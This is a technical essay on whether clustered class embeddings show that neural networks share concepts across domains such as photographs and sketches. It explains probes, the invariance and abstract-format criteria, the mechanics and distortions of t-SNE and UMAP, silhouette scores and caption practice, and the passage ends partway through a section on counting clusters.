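# Do Class Clusters in an Embedding Show That a Model Has Learned Shared Concepts Across Domains?

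## The question and the three possible arrangements of clusters

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, until the last one produces an answer such as a label or a translated word. The list at a chosen layer is the network's embedding of that input. It often has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and researchers can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They often draw these points on a flat map to see which inputs the network places near one another. The inputs usually come from a test set, a collection of examples not used in training.

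The points on such maps tend to gather in clusters, groups whose members lie closer to each other than to other points. Clusters that match familiar categories can suggest that the network has learned those categories as concepts, but this is harder to judge when the inputs come in several forms. A category such as "clock" is a class, and the form in which it appears, such as a photograph, sketch, language or script, is a domain. A network might have one concept of a clock that covers both photographs and sketches, or it might have learned photographed clocks and sketched clocks as two unrelated things that share a label. The question is whether the clusters can show which of these has happened.

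*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) is an early study of whether sentences cluster by language or by meaning inside a translation network. The network translated between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, and the test used 74 sentences, each in all three languages. On a map of the network's internal states, translations of the same sentence generally fell close together whatever the source language, which the paper describes as "strong visual evidence of a shared representation". A second network was trained to translate from Portuguese into English and from English into Spanish. Many of its translations directly from Portuguese into Spanish, a pairing absent from its training data, fell in a separate region, and these tended to be worse.

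Besides mapping embeddings, researchers can examine them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings afterwards to find out what can be learned from them. A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Geometrically, this draws a flat boundary through the space, and the weights give the direction in which an input becomes, say, more clock-like. If a linear probe succeeds, the embedding holds the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

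### Clocks and butterflies

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of clocks and butterflies, each shown in photographs and sketches. Two classes in two domains make four class-domain pairs. Suppose a network embeds a few hundred pictures from each pair, and the pictures from each pair form a cluster. The four clusters could then be arranged in three ways.

In the merged arrangement there are two clusters. Photographed and sketched clocks mingle in one of them, butterflies of both sorts in the other.

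The aligned arrangement has four clusters, which can be pictured at the corners of a rectangle, with photographs on the left, sketches on the right, clocks at the top and butterflies at the bottom. The step from butterfly to clock is the same for photographs and sketches.

The unaligned arrangement also has four clusters, but the direction from butterflies to clocks among the photographs has no consistent relation to the direction among the sketches. Clusters placed at random in a high-dimensional space would look like this, because two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Shen and colleagues draw a worse case, in which clocks are above butterflies among the sketches and below them among the photographs, so a boundary learned from the sketches would mislabel every photograph.

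The number of clusters follows from the number of classes, C, and the number of domains, D. The last column of the table gives the counts for Office-Home, an image collection that *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026) uses as a benchmark. Office-Home has 65 categories, each in four styles of picture.

| Arrangement | Clusters expected | Clocks and butterflies | Office-Home |
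|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | C | 2 | 65 |
| Aligned | C × D | 4 | 260 |
| Unaligned | C × D | 4 | 260 |

Counting clusters can therefore provide evidence for or against merging, but it cannot distinguish an aligned arrangement from an unaligned one. A real embedding can also mix patterns, as in Google's second translation network, where the languages overlapped in some regions but not in others.

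The geometry of an embedding doesn't determine which label is the class and which is the domain. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with photographs and sketches of dogs and cats. A dog-versus-cat boundary learned on photographs can work on sketches, and a photograph-versus-sketch boundary learned on dogs can work on cats. The aligned arrangement supports both kinds of transfer. The merged arrangement supports only the first, because photographs and sketches of the same class coincide and no probe can tell them apart.

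### Four claims that one plot may have to support

The weakest conclusion to draw from a clustered plot is that the classes are distinguishable, meaning that some boundary separates clocks from butterflies. Even unaligned clusters are usually distinguishable if the space has enough dimensions. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Linear probes learned all 35 almost perfectly, including splits that have no arithmetic meaning. In a harder test, a probe learned a split from some of the digits and had to apply it to the others. Only the two splits from the network's training did better than a random arrangement would.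 The network had not organised its embeddings around the other 33, even though probes could read them.

A stronger claim is that the same class corresponds across domains, so that whatever separates clocks from butterflies in photographs also separates them in sketches. Supporting this claim requires comparing the domains with each other. HaoChen and colleagues illustrate this with two layouts, each containing four separate clusters for two breeds of dog and two of cat. A boundary learned from Brittany dogs and Persian cats also separates bulldogs from tabbies in one layout but not in the other. They call separability "a different, weaker notion" than this kind of transfer.

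It is easy to find current work that infers shared representations across domains from distinct class clusters. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation*, for example, shows maps with a distinct cluster for each class and concludes that the network has learned domain-invariant representations. But the classes would look just as distinct if every point on the map came from a single domain. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 84 per cent for transfers between Office-Home's domains, which is more direct evidence about whether classes correspond across domains.

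A still stronger claim is that the model can handle new class-domain pairs. For example, a network might train on clocks in both photographs and sketches, but on butterflies only in photographs, and then be given a sketched butterfly. Its success with familiar pairs does not show whether it will handle this one, since training may have taught it each pair separately. Pairs described as new may be new only in a limited sense. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, the network had already trained on unlabelled pictures from both domains, and only the labels of one domain were missing. Bernardi and colleagues, who also recorded brain activity in monkeys, acknowledge a similar limit. The conditions they held back were new to the probe, but the monkeys had encountered all of them many times.

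*Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (2022) draws the stronger conclusion, suggesting that its features generalise to unseen domains because the clusters on its map separate the categories and mix photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings. The map is a reasonable hint of this in the version of the experiment that left paintings out of training. If the model had trained on all four domains, the same map would not have shown whether its features generalise to unseen ones.

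Geometry does matter for new pairs, as a theorem in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) shows. The theorem covers embeddings that are sums of separate parts, one for each property of the input, with the parts for different properties at right angles. If there are k two-valued properties, a linear readout trained on a suitable set of 1 + k combinations gets every property right on all the others. Class and domain are two properties, so training the readout on three of the four clock and butterfly pairs is enough for it to get the fourth right. But the theorem assumes that the fourth pair's embedding already fits this pattern, and checking that requires keeping sketched butterflies out of the network's own training.

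The most demanding claim is about mechanism, that one shared internal variable drives the model's answers to both a photographed clock and a sketched one. Correct answers cannot establish this, even on new pairs. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same image of a skull, one produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and the other by conventional training. Their internal workings differed radically. In the conventionally trained network, information about what should be a single concept was split into disconnected pieces, and different pieces were used in different contexts. Both networks were tiny, and each produced only one picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are fractured in the same way, but their experiments do not test this.

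Bernardi and colleagues raise a related worry about their monkeys. The monkeys had to work out, without being told, which of two sets of rules was in force, and they performed well above chance. They could in principle have done this with a large look-up table of trial sequences, without representing the rule set at all.

Evidence for a shared variable has to come from inside the computation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looks for one that carries numbers across modalities and operations. It starts with a part of the network's internal state that causally affects the answer, removes the directions from which the digit can be read directly, and tests whether the distances between numbers still match across conditions. On numbers not used to fit the comparison, the distances correlated at 0.77. The same number of random directions, also free of the digit readout, gave 0.55. The difference between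 these correlations is more informative than the 0.77 alone, because even random directions show considerable similarity.

### Two criteria for a shared concept

Even with all this evidence, researchers would still have to define "shared concept", and they use two criteria for it.

Under the criterion of invariance, the domain disappears from the embedding. Nothing in the list of numbers gives away whether the clock was a photograph or a sketch. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, build this into training. One part of their network learns to identify the domain from the embedding, while the layers that produce the embedding learn to defeat it. The intuition is that a classifier with no access to the domain cannot treat photographs and sketches differently. Behind it stands a theorem of Ben-David and colleagues about a source domain,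 where labels are available, and a target domain, where they are not. Leaving out terms for sample size, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + λ

The distance measures how well a classifier of a given type can tell the two domains' embeddings apart. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of that type can reach on both domains. If the distance is zero and λ is small, a classifier of that type that does well on the source must also do well on the target.

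However, erasing the domain can make λ large. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* with points on a line. The source domain fills the stretch from −1 to 0, and its upper half is the positive class. The target fills the stretch from 1 to 2, and its lower half is positive. Shifting the source up by one and the target down by one makes both fill the stretch from 0 to 1. Every point then has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier's two error rates add up to 1. In the running example, an embedding could likewise place photographed clocks on top of sketched butterflies and photographed butterflies on top of sketched clocks. The result would be two tidy clusters with the domains thoroughly mixed, but neither cluster would be a concept. An invariant embedding has the merged arrangement only if each class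 is also distributed the same way in both domains.

The other criterion, abstract format, requires the same readout to work in every domain, whatever else the embedding contains. The term comes from neuroscience, where Bernardi and colleagues count a variable as abstract when a linear probe trained under some conditions also works under conditions it has not seen. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, connect this to the familiar idea that in language models the step from "queen" to "king" is parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". The aligned arrangement, which keeps its four clusters separate, and the merged arrangement both meet this criterion.

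The case for abstract format is that it allows transfer between domains, as invariance was meant to, without discarding information. A person who recognises a sketched clock also notices that it is a sketch. Shen and colleagues found something comparable in networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of the same image. Classifiers could tell the domain from these embeddings with an error of 8 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for networks trained using Ganin and colleagues' method, but accuracy in the target domain was almost equal, at 44.9 and 45.8 per cent. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) adds that forcing a whole model to become invariant can make it forget fine-grained features from its earlier training.

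Abstract format comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how parallel the steps must be to count. Yang and colleagues score it from the angle between the steps, with 1 for perfectly parallel, and an image network they trained on simple three-dimensional shapes levelled off well below 1. The criterion also assumes a linear readout, so it would exclude a concept that only a more complicated readout could carry across domains.

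Neither criterion implies the other, since aligned clusters have abstract format without invariance, and the swapped clocks and butterflies have invariance without abstract format. The two are easy to confuse because "invariant" can describe either the embeddings or the rule applied to them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) distinguishes these senses and constructs a problem in which matching the embeddings across domains does worse than guessing, although a classifier trained on the source domain alone would have transferred. Four clean clusters of clocks and butterflies therefore count against a shared concept under the invariance criterion, but whether they have abstract format is unknown until someone trains a probe on the photographs and tests it on the sketches.

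## What a UMAP or t-SNE plot shows and what it discards

Researchers usually plot a map of the embeddings before running a test of that kind, and sometimes plot one instead of running the test. Most of these maps are made with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both algorithms assign each embedding a position in a two-dimensional plot. The literature often calls the resulting map an embedding too, which is easy to confuse with the network's own embedding.

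A two-dimensional map generally can't preserve all the distances between points in a higher-dimensional space. For example, eleven points can all be the same distance apart in ten dimensions, but only three can be on a page. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, and they don't reliably preserve longer distances.

### How t-SNE draws a map

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the algorithm. It begins in the full space, where it converts the distance d from each point i to every other point j into a probability:

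p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over every point except i, so the probabilities for point i add up to 1. They fall with distance along a bell curve centred on point i, and σᵢ is the curve's width.

The user chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width σᵢ that gives each point that value. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy of the probabilities, and it works as a smoothed count of neighbours. If a point's probability is spread evenly over 30 others, its perplexity is 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range. Higher values bring in more distant points. The *Parameter guide* for openTSNE, a widely available implementation, compares perplexities of 30 and 500 and notes that the higher value preserves the broad layout better but can obscure local detail.

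The algorithm then averages the two directions, so that each pair of points has a single weight, with n the number of points:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

On the map it computes a matching weight from the distance r between two points, this time with a different curve:

q(i,j) = (1 + r(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r(k,l)²)⁻¹

Here the sum covers all pairs. The new curve falls off much more slowly than a bell curve, which stretches the map. Ignoring the sums, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of about 1.2σ in the full space and 1 on the map, while a weight of 0.01 corresponds to about 3σ and 10. The second distance is about 2.6 times the first in the full space and ten times the first on the map. Van der Maaten and Hinton designed t-SNE to widen gaps in this way because, with bell curves on both sides, many weak attractions crush the points together in the middle of the map and close the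 gaps between natural clusters.

The loss, which the algorithm tries to make as small as possible, measures the mismatch between the two sets of weights:

loss = Σ p(i,j) log( p(i,j) / q(i,j) )

The t-SNE loss penalises some errors far more than others. If two points are close neighbours in the embedding (p = 0.01) but the map puts them far apart (q = 0.0001), the pair adds 0.046 to the loss. If two points are distant in the embedding (p = 0.0001) but the map puts them side by side (q = 0.01), the pair's term is about −0.0005. The loss penalises this second error only indirectly, because the pair uses up some of the total weight that all pairs on the map share.

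The map starts as a small random cloud. At each step the algorithm moves every point slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, as if springs joined all the pairs. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied every p by 4 for the first 50. This "early exaggeration" pulls natural clusters into tight groups with empty space between them, so that they can move past each other. The loss has many local minima, so different starting clouds can lead to different maps. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting from principal component analysis (PCA), the flat projection that keeps as much of the data's variance as possible, so that the broad layout has some basis in the data.

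### How UMAP draws a map

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their algorithm from topology, but in practice it builds a graph and then lays the graph out. It links each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting called n_neighbors, and gives each link a weight:

v(j|i) = exp(−(d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

ρᵢ is the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour. Subtracting it gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 when k is 15. Points outside the k nearest get no link at all. The two directions then combine in such a way that a link that is strong in either direction stays strong:

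v(i,j) = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i) · v(i|j)

On the map, the weight depends on the distance r between two points:

w(i,j) = 1 / (1 + a · r(i,j)²ᵇ)

The constants a and b come from the setting min_dist. The algorithm fits them to a curve that stays at 1 up to the distance min_dist and then falls off exponentially. The lower min_dist is, the more tightly points can pack. McInnes and colleagues call min_dist essentially aesthetic, so a reader shouldn't treat the tightness of a UMAP cluster as a measurement.

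The n_neighbors setting affects the structure more. Low values bring out fine detail and can break the graph into disconnected pieces, while high values average out the detail and show broader patterns. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP with few neighbours on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, the maps showed structure that came only from chance in the sampling. They compare this to seeing constellations in the stars, and they advise particular care with fewer than 500 points.

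UMAP's loss has two parts:

loss = Σ v log(v/w) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − w))

The first part pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. The map usually starts from a spectral layout, which takes its coordinates from the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph and places well-linked points near one another. The algorithm then goes through the links and pulls each linked pair together, more often when the link has a high weight. After each pull, it pushes one point of the pair away from a few points chosen at random.

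In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) attribute the main difference between UMAP and t-SNE to their attractive and repulsive forces. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are more compact and pronounced. When applied to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised subtopics such as individual countries. Either algorithm is a reasonable choice, but the number of clusters a reader sees depends on which one is used. According to Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, repulsion controls the boundaries of UMAP's clusters and the distances between them.

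*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proves that UMAP performs spectral clustering on its neighbour graph, dividing the graph into groups with few links between them. The equivalence is exact for one choice of the curve that converts map distance to similarity, and approximate for the default curve. A gap on a UMAP map is therefore a sign that few neighbour links cross it.

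### Which readings follow

Much of the evidence on how far to trust these maps comes from single-cell biology, where each point is a cell described by the activity of thousands of genes. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, measured what t-SNE and UMAP preserve in three such datasets. More than 90 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of its own type, but fewer than 40 per cent were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The maps therefore lose most exact neighbours but replace them with other cells that are close by in the full space. For handwritten digits, van der Maaten and Hinton found that giving each point the label of its nearest neighbour produced an error rate of 5.13 per cent on a t-SNE map and 5.75 per cent on the original pixels.

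If photographs and sketches of clocks are mixed throughout one cluster on a map of both domains, that is reasonable evidence that they are also neighbours in the embedding. Two separate clusters are harder to interpret. Suppose that in the embedding, neighbouring photographs of clocks are 1 unit apart, photographs and sketches of the same class are 3 units apart, and clocks and butterflies are 30 units apart. With a few hundred pictures of each class in each domain, every picture's 15 nearest neighbours will share both its class and its domain. The map will show four clusters, but it won't show that the gap between domains is a tenth of the gap between classes.

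When no neighbour links connect two clusters, the starting layout and the repulsion between points determine where the clusters appear on the plot. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) describes the relative positions of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP maps as largely arbitrary. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP captures more of the broad structure of the data than t-SNE, but they also say it may be the wrong choice when that structure is the main interest.

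We therefore can't use the map to check what matters most for a shared concept, which is whether the directions between clusters match across domains. In the aligned arrangement, the step from butterflies to clocks is the same in photographs as in sketches. But a map can scatter four aligned clusters so that the steps point in different directions, or arrange four unaligned ones in a neat rectangle. We can't tell from either picture whether a probe trained on photographs will work on sketches.

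The sizes and densities of clusters are unreliable for another reason. Both algorithms adjust σᵢ to the crowding around each point. If the sketches of clocks were spread ten times as widely as the photographs, their σᵢ values would be ten times larger and their weights would be the same. The UMAP software includes a variant, densMAP, that also preserves local density.

t-SNE and UMAP can also make continuous variation look like separate groups. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. People with ancestry from several groups, such as a child with parents from different continents, can appear inside one cluster instead of between two. PCA placed people from Central and South America, many of whom have indigenous ancestry as well as recent European and African ancestry, between the clusters for those regions. If a network represented rough sketches as halfway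 between photographs and line drawings, a t-SNE or UMAP map might similarly place the sketches inside one of those two clusters.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clusters the outputs of a layer in a neural network that processes radio signals. Clustering after a UMAP reduction gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP gave 139, which were easier to interpret because some matched high or low signal quality. The paper suggests that UMAP may have split continuous regions, but does not prove it.

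### The strength of the clusters

The usual number for how well clusters separate is the silhouette score. For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a dataset's score is the average over its points. For example, if two clocks are at positions 0 and 2 on a line and two butterflies are at 10 and 12, the clock at 0 has a = 2 and b = 11, so s is 9/11, or 0.82. The clock at 2 has a = 2 and b = 9, so s is 7/9, or 0.78. The butterflies have the same two scores, so the average is 0.80. A score near 0 means the clusters hardly separate, and a negative score means they overlap.

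In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use the silhouette score to show that nobody can infer the strength of clusters from a t-SNE map. They prove that for almost any dataset with clusters, there is an impostor dataset that has exactly the same set of possible finished maps at every perplexity, but whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. A map with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score of 0.01.

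The reason is a line of algebra. Add the same constant C to every squared distance in the formula for p(j|i), and each term becomes:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities don't change, so the perplexity and the widths don't either, and t-SNE minimizes the same objective. But the distances change a great deal. In the table's example, the squared distances are 900 larger.

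| From the clock at 0 | Original distance | Distance after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| To the other clock | 2 | 30.1 |
| To the nearer butterfly | 10 | 31.6 |
| To the farther butterfly | 12 | 32.3 |
| Silhouette score of this clock | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The average over all four points drops from 0.80 to 0.05. The shifted points no longer fit on a line, but they fit in three dimensions.

Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 coordinates each. The two datasets' t-SNE maps are almost impossible to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters are far weaker when measured by distance. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many analysts do, breaks the exact equality, but in tests on artificial data, datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps.

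The impostor dataset does have clusters of a kind. Adding a constant to all squared distances amounts to giving each point an extra coordinate in a direction no other point uses. This preserves the order of the distances, and so every point's nearest neighbours, but it makes the variation peculiar to each point much larger than the differences between groups. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such variation may be useful, because it can filter out high-dimensional noise. That may help someone asking whether clocks and butterflies differ at all, but the map no longer shows how far apart they are.

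Small changes in the data can also produce large changes in the map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and altered the distances by about 1 per cent. t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the alteration. They prove that any map t-SNE can produce can be produced from data arbitrarily close to equidistant. This is relevant in practice because distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal.

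Adding a single point to a dataset can hide its clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clearly. They then added one point at the average position of all the others, and the clusters vanished from the map. In so many dimensions, two members of a cluster are about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the cluster's centre. The added point was therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE gave it the weight that had previously linked members of the same cluster. For the lowest possible perplexity, 1, they prove that adding one point can make t-SNE unable to distinguish a clustered dataset from a completely unclustered one. Their experiments used ordinary perplexities, and the result held with 5,000 points.

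They also tried this on a language model's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points placed to bridge the topics halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 points far from all the articles did not have this effect, because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters. Another theorem limits how isolated any single point can appear on a t-SNE map, whatever the data. An input whose embedding is far from all the others may therefore appear at the edge of an ordinary class cluster.

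These theorems are all about t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues also report experiments with UMAP. UMAP's maps of the single-cell impostor and the original had much the same clusters, but in different positions. Its maps of the nearly equidistant points were as unstable as t-SNE's. Adding one point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, though adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, and tended to put them deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did. UMAP's formula helps explain why it behaves similarly to t-SNE. Because UMAP subtracts ρᵢ, its weights stay the same when a constant is added to all the distances, rather than to the squared distances as in t-SNE.

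### The case for the maps

Bergam and colleagues recount proofs by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018) that t-SNE's map shows the clusters in the data if they are sufficiently compact and well separated. A reader of a published plot has to reason in reverse, from clusters in the map to clusters in the data, and the impostors show that this inference is less secure. The proofs also require strong separation. Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not display even after reasonable tuning.

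The dispute has been sharpest in biology, where Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that reducing data to two dimensions distorts it so heavily that the maps are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses". To make the point, they wrote a program that fits data to any chosen outline, including an elephant. The elephant map preserved the distances between the centres of cell types and the spread within each type at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

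Lause and colleagues reproduced these measurements but objected that both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. The elephant map did badly on measures of neighbourhoods and classes. Fewer than 62 per cent of a cell's neighbours on that map shared its type, against more than 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP. The cell-type labels came from clustering, which might have favoured maps that show clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells of known type and got the same result.

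They also found that the cell types had a much higher silhouette score on the maps than in the full space. They attribute the low full-space score to the number of dimensions, which makes all the distances similar. This may be right, and it fits the impostor result, where variation specific to each point hides the groups. But a silhouette score computed on a map measures separation on the map, so a paper that reports it as a property of the network's embedding will usually overstate the separation.

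De Bodt and colleagues give the most careful defence of the maps. They regard them as exploratory tools for noticing things nobody had thought to look for, and ask that any resulting hypothesis be tested separately. Maps have revealed wrong labels, duplicated samples and clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. The review has 21 authors, including McInnes, who co-created UMAP, and Kobak, who also co-wrote the reply to Chari and Pachter, so this is partly a defence by the methods' developers. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances and advise against using them for quantitative analysis.

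The defence of these plots supports the claim that a class visible on a map usually corresponds to a real neighbourhood in the data, but it does not cover the relations between clusters in different domains, which matter for the question of shared concepts.

### Choices that matter when there are several domains

Mapping photographs and sketches together can show whether they mix, because each point's neighbours can come from either domain, whereas separate maps of the two domains cannot show this. Rotating or mirroring a map leaves its distances unchanged, and the relative positions of the clusters are largely arbitrary. Clocks might therefore appear at the top of both maps, or at the top of one and the bottom of the other, and neither result would be evidence about whether the domains correspond.

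A plot can also mislead if an analyst fits the map to one domain and then adds the other. *The Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) Method for Dimensionality Reduction*, an R package by Melville, can add new points to an existing map. If the map were fitted to photographs and the sketches added afterwards, each sketch's neighbours could only be photographs, and UMAP gives the nearest neighbour full weight at any distance. The sketches would land among the photographs even if the two were far apart in the embedding.

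Melville's package also accepts labels, an option McInnes and colleagues outlined in their original paper. It builds a second graph from the labels and intersects it with the graph from the data. This weakens the links between points with different labels, so the classes move apart on the map whether or not the network separated them. De Bodt and colleagues note that such supervised methods have a different goal from displaying the data faithfully, and that the two goals can conflict. A supervised map is useful when someone wants points organised by known categories, but using it as evidence that the network learned those categories is circular. Van der Maaten and Hinton used labels only to colour the points after the algorithm had placed them.

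Colouring points only by class can hide the domain completely. If clocks are blue and butterflies are orange, a blue cluster looks the same whether photographs and sketches mix inside it or occupy opposite halves. A plot can show both by using colour for the class and marker shape for the domain, or the same map can be printed twice, coloured by class and then by domain. On crowded maps, sketches drawn last can cover the photographs beneath them. Drawing the points in random order avoids this, and roughly equal numbers from each domain make mixing easier to judge by eye. Mixing should be measured in the full embedding space.

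Both algorithms use random numbers, so the map also depends on the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Van der Maaten and Hinton remark that picking the best map from several runs is much less of a problem than picking the model that does best on test data, because the aim is only to see structure in the data at hand. That is fair for exploration, but it no longer holds once the map is used as evidence for a claim, since a researcher who expects photographs and sketches to merge can keep running the algorithm until they appear to.

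### How stable the maps are, and how people misread them

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets at its default settings, n_neighbors of 15 and min_dist of 0.1. They ran it 1,000 times on each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 times on larger ones. They compared two maps by shifting, rotating and rescaling one to fit the other as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining distance. The maps varied much more between runs on some datasets than on others. On one dataset, made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

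Maps that are stable across runs can also mislead. The maps of a single round cloud of random points were nearly identical over 1,000 runs, yet all of them showed dense and sparse patches that came from chance. Comparing several seeds would have given an analyst false confidence in these patches. Nylund and colleagues therefore suggest adding a little noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1 or 5 per cent reduced the spurious patterns without much effect on the usual measures of map quality. Larger amounts damaged the local neighbourhoods, though they improved some measures of the broad layout.

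Nylund and colleagues also combine runs by aligning the maps and taking each point's median position. On average, this median map did about as well as a single run on most measures. They show the variation between runs in several ways, including a row of maps ordered by how much each differs from a reference map, and an ellipse around each point covering its positions across runs. The row of maps is probably the most useful for a claim about clusters, because readers can count the clusters in each map themselves. The researchers have not yet tested which display helps people draw better conclusions.

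People still misread these plots despite years of warnings. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, an online guide, uses simple cases to prevent common misreadings. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* cites several cautions against inferring distances between clusters from the maps, and offers a test for points with suspect positions. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted methods in 21,249 scientific papers and read 71 closely, from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation was common, particularly in conclusions drawn from how a plot looked. A typical mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters on the map as a measure of their similarity. The survey left out computer science, so it provides no rate for papers about neural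 networks.

Nylund and colleagues describe a UMAP plot, coloured by self-reported race, published by a study that aims to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. Critics objected that its neat clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined. Readers could not tell from the plot how much of the neatness came from UMAP.

### What a caption must state

The caption of a UMAP or t-SNE plot should give readers enough detail to avoid misreading it. It should state which layer the embeddings come from, how many inputs there are of each class in each domain, and whether the network trained on any of them. It should also name the algorithm and give its settings (perplexity for t-SNE, n_neighbors and min_dist for UMAP), the distance measure, any PCA applied first, and the starting layout. Readers also need to know whether all the domains were projected together,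 whether the algorithm received labels, what colour and shape stand for, how many runs there were, and how the one shown was chosen. If the text makes a claim about separation, the caption should include a separation score computed on the full-dimensional embeddings.

For an invented experiment with clocks and butterflies, this fits in a few lines:

> This UMAP plot shows final-layer embeddings of 2,000 test images, 500 for each class in each domain. Colour shows class and marker shape shows domain. UMAP was fitted to all the images together, without labels or PCA, using Euclidean distance, n_neighbors 15, min_dist 0.1 and spectral initialisation. The plot uses the first of 20 seeds, all of which gave four clusters. Distances between clusters on the plot are not meaningful. The silhouette score for the four class-domain groups is 0.21 in the embedding and 0.74 on the plot.

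## Counting clusters and measuring how domains mix

Researchers usually count clusters by eye. This works for a few well-separated groups, but readers can disagree about whether a group with a narrow middle is one cluster or two. Nobody can reliably count by eye the 260 clusters that an Office-Home map might contain. Clustering algorithms apply the same rule to every group, but someone still has to decide how wide a gap must be to separate two clusters.

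### How an algorithm arrives at a number

The analyst gives the k-means algorithm a number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It returns k clusters even if the data have none, so analysts try several values of k and commonly pick the one with the highest silhouette score. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025) explain in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* that the score was originally meant for choosing the number of clusters in this way.

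The answer depends on the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose distances are like those in the earlier UMAP example, averaging 1 unit within a class-domain pair, 3 between a photograph and a sketch of the same class, and 30 between classes. With k = 4, a typical image has a = 1 and b = 3, so its silhouette score is 0.67. With k = 2, its cluster contains both domains in equal numbers, so a = 2, b = 30 and the score is 0.93. The rule therefore picks two clusters, although the UMAP map showed four. Both counts are accurate at different resolutions, since there are two classes and four class-domain pairs.

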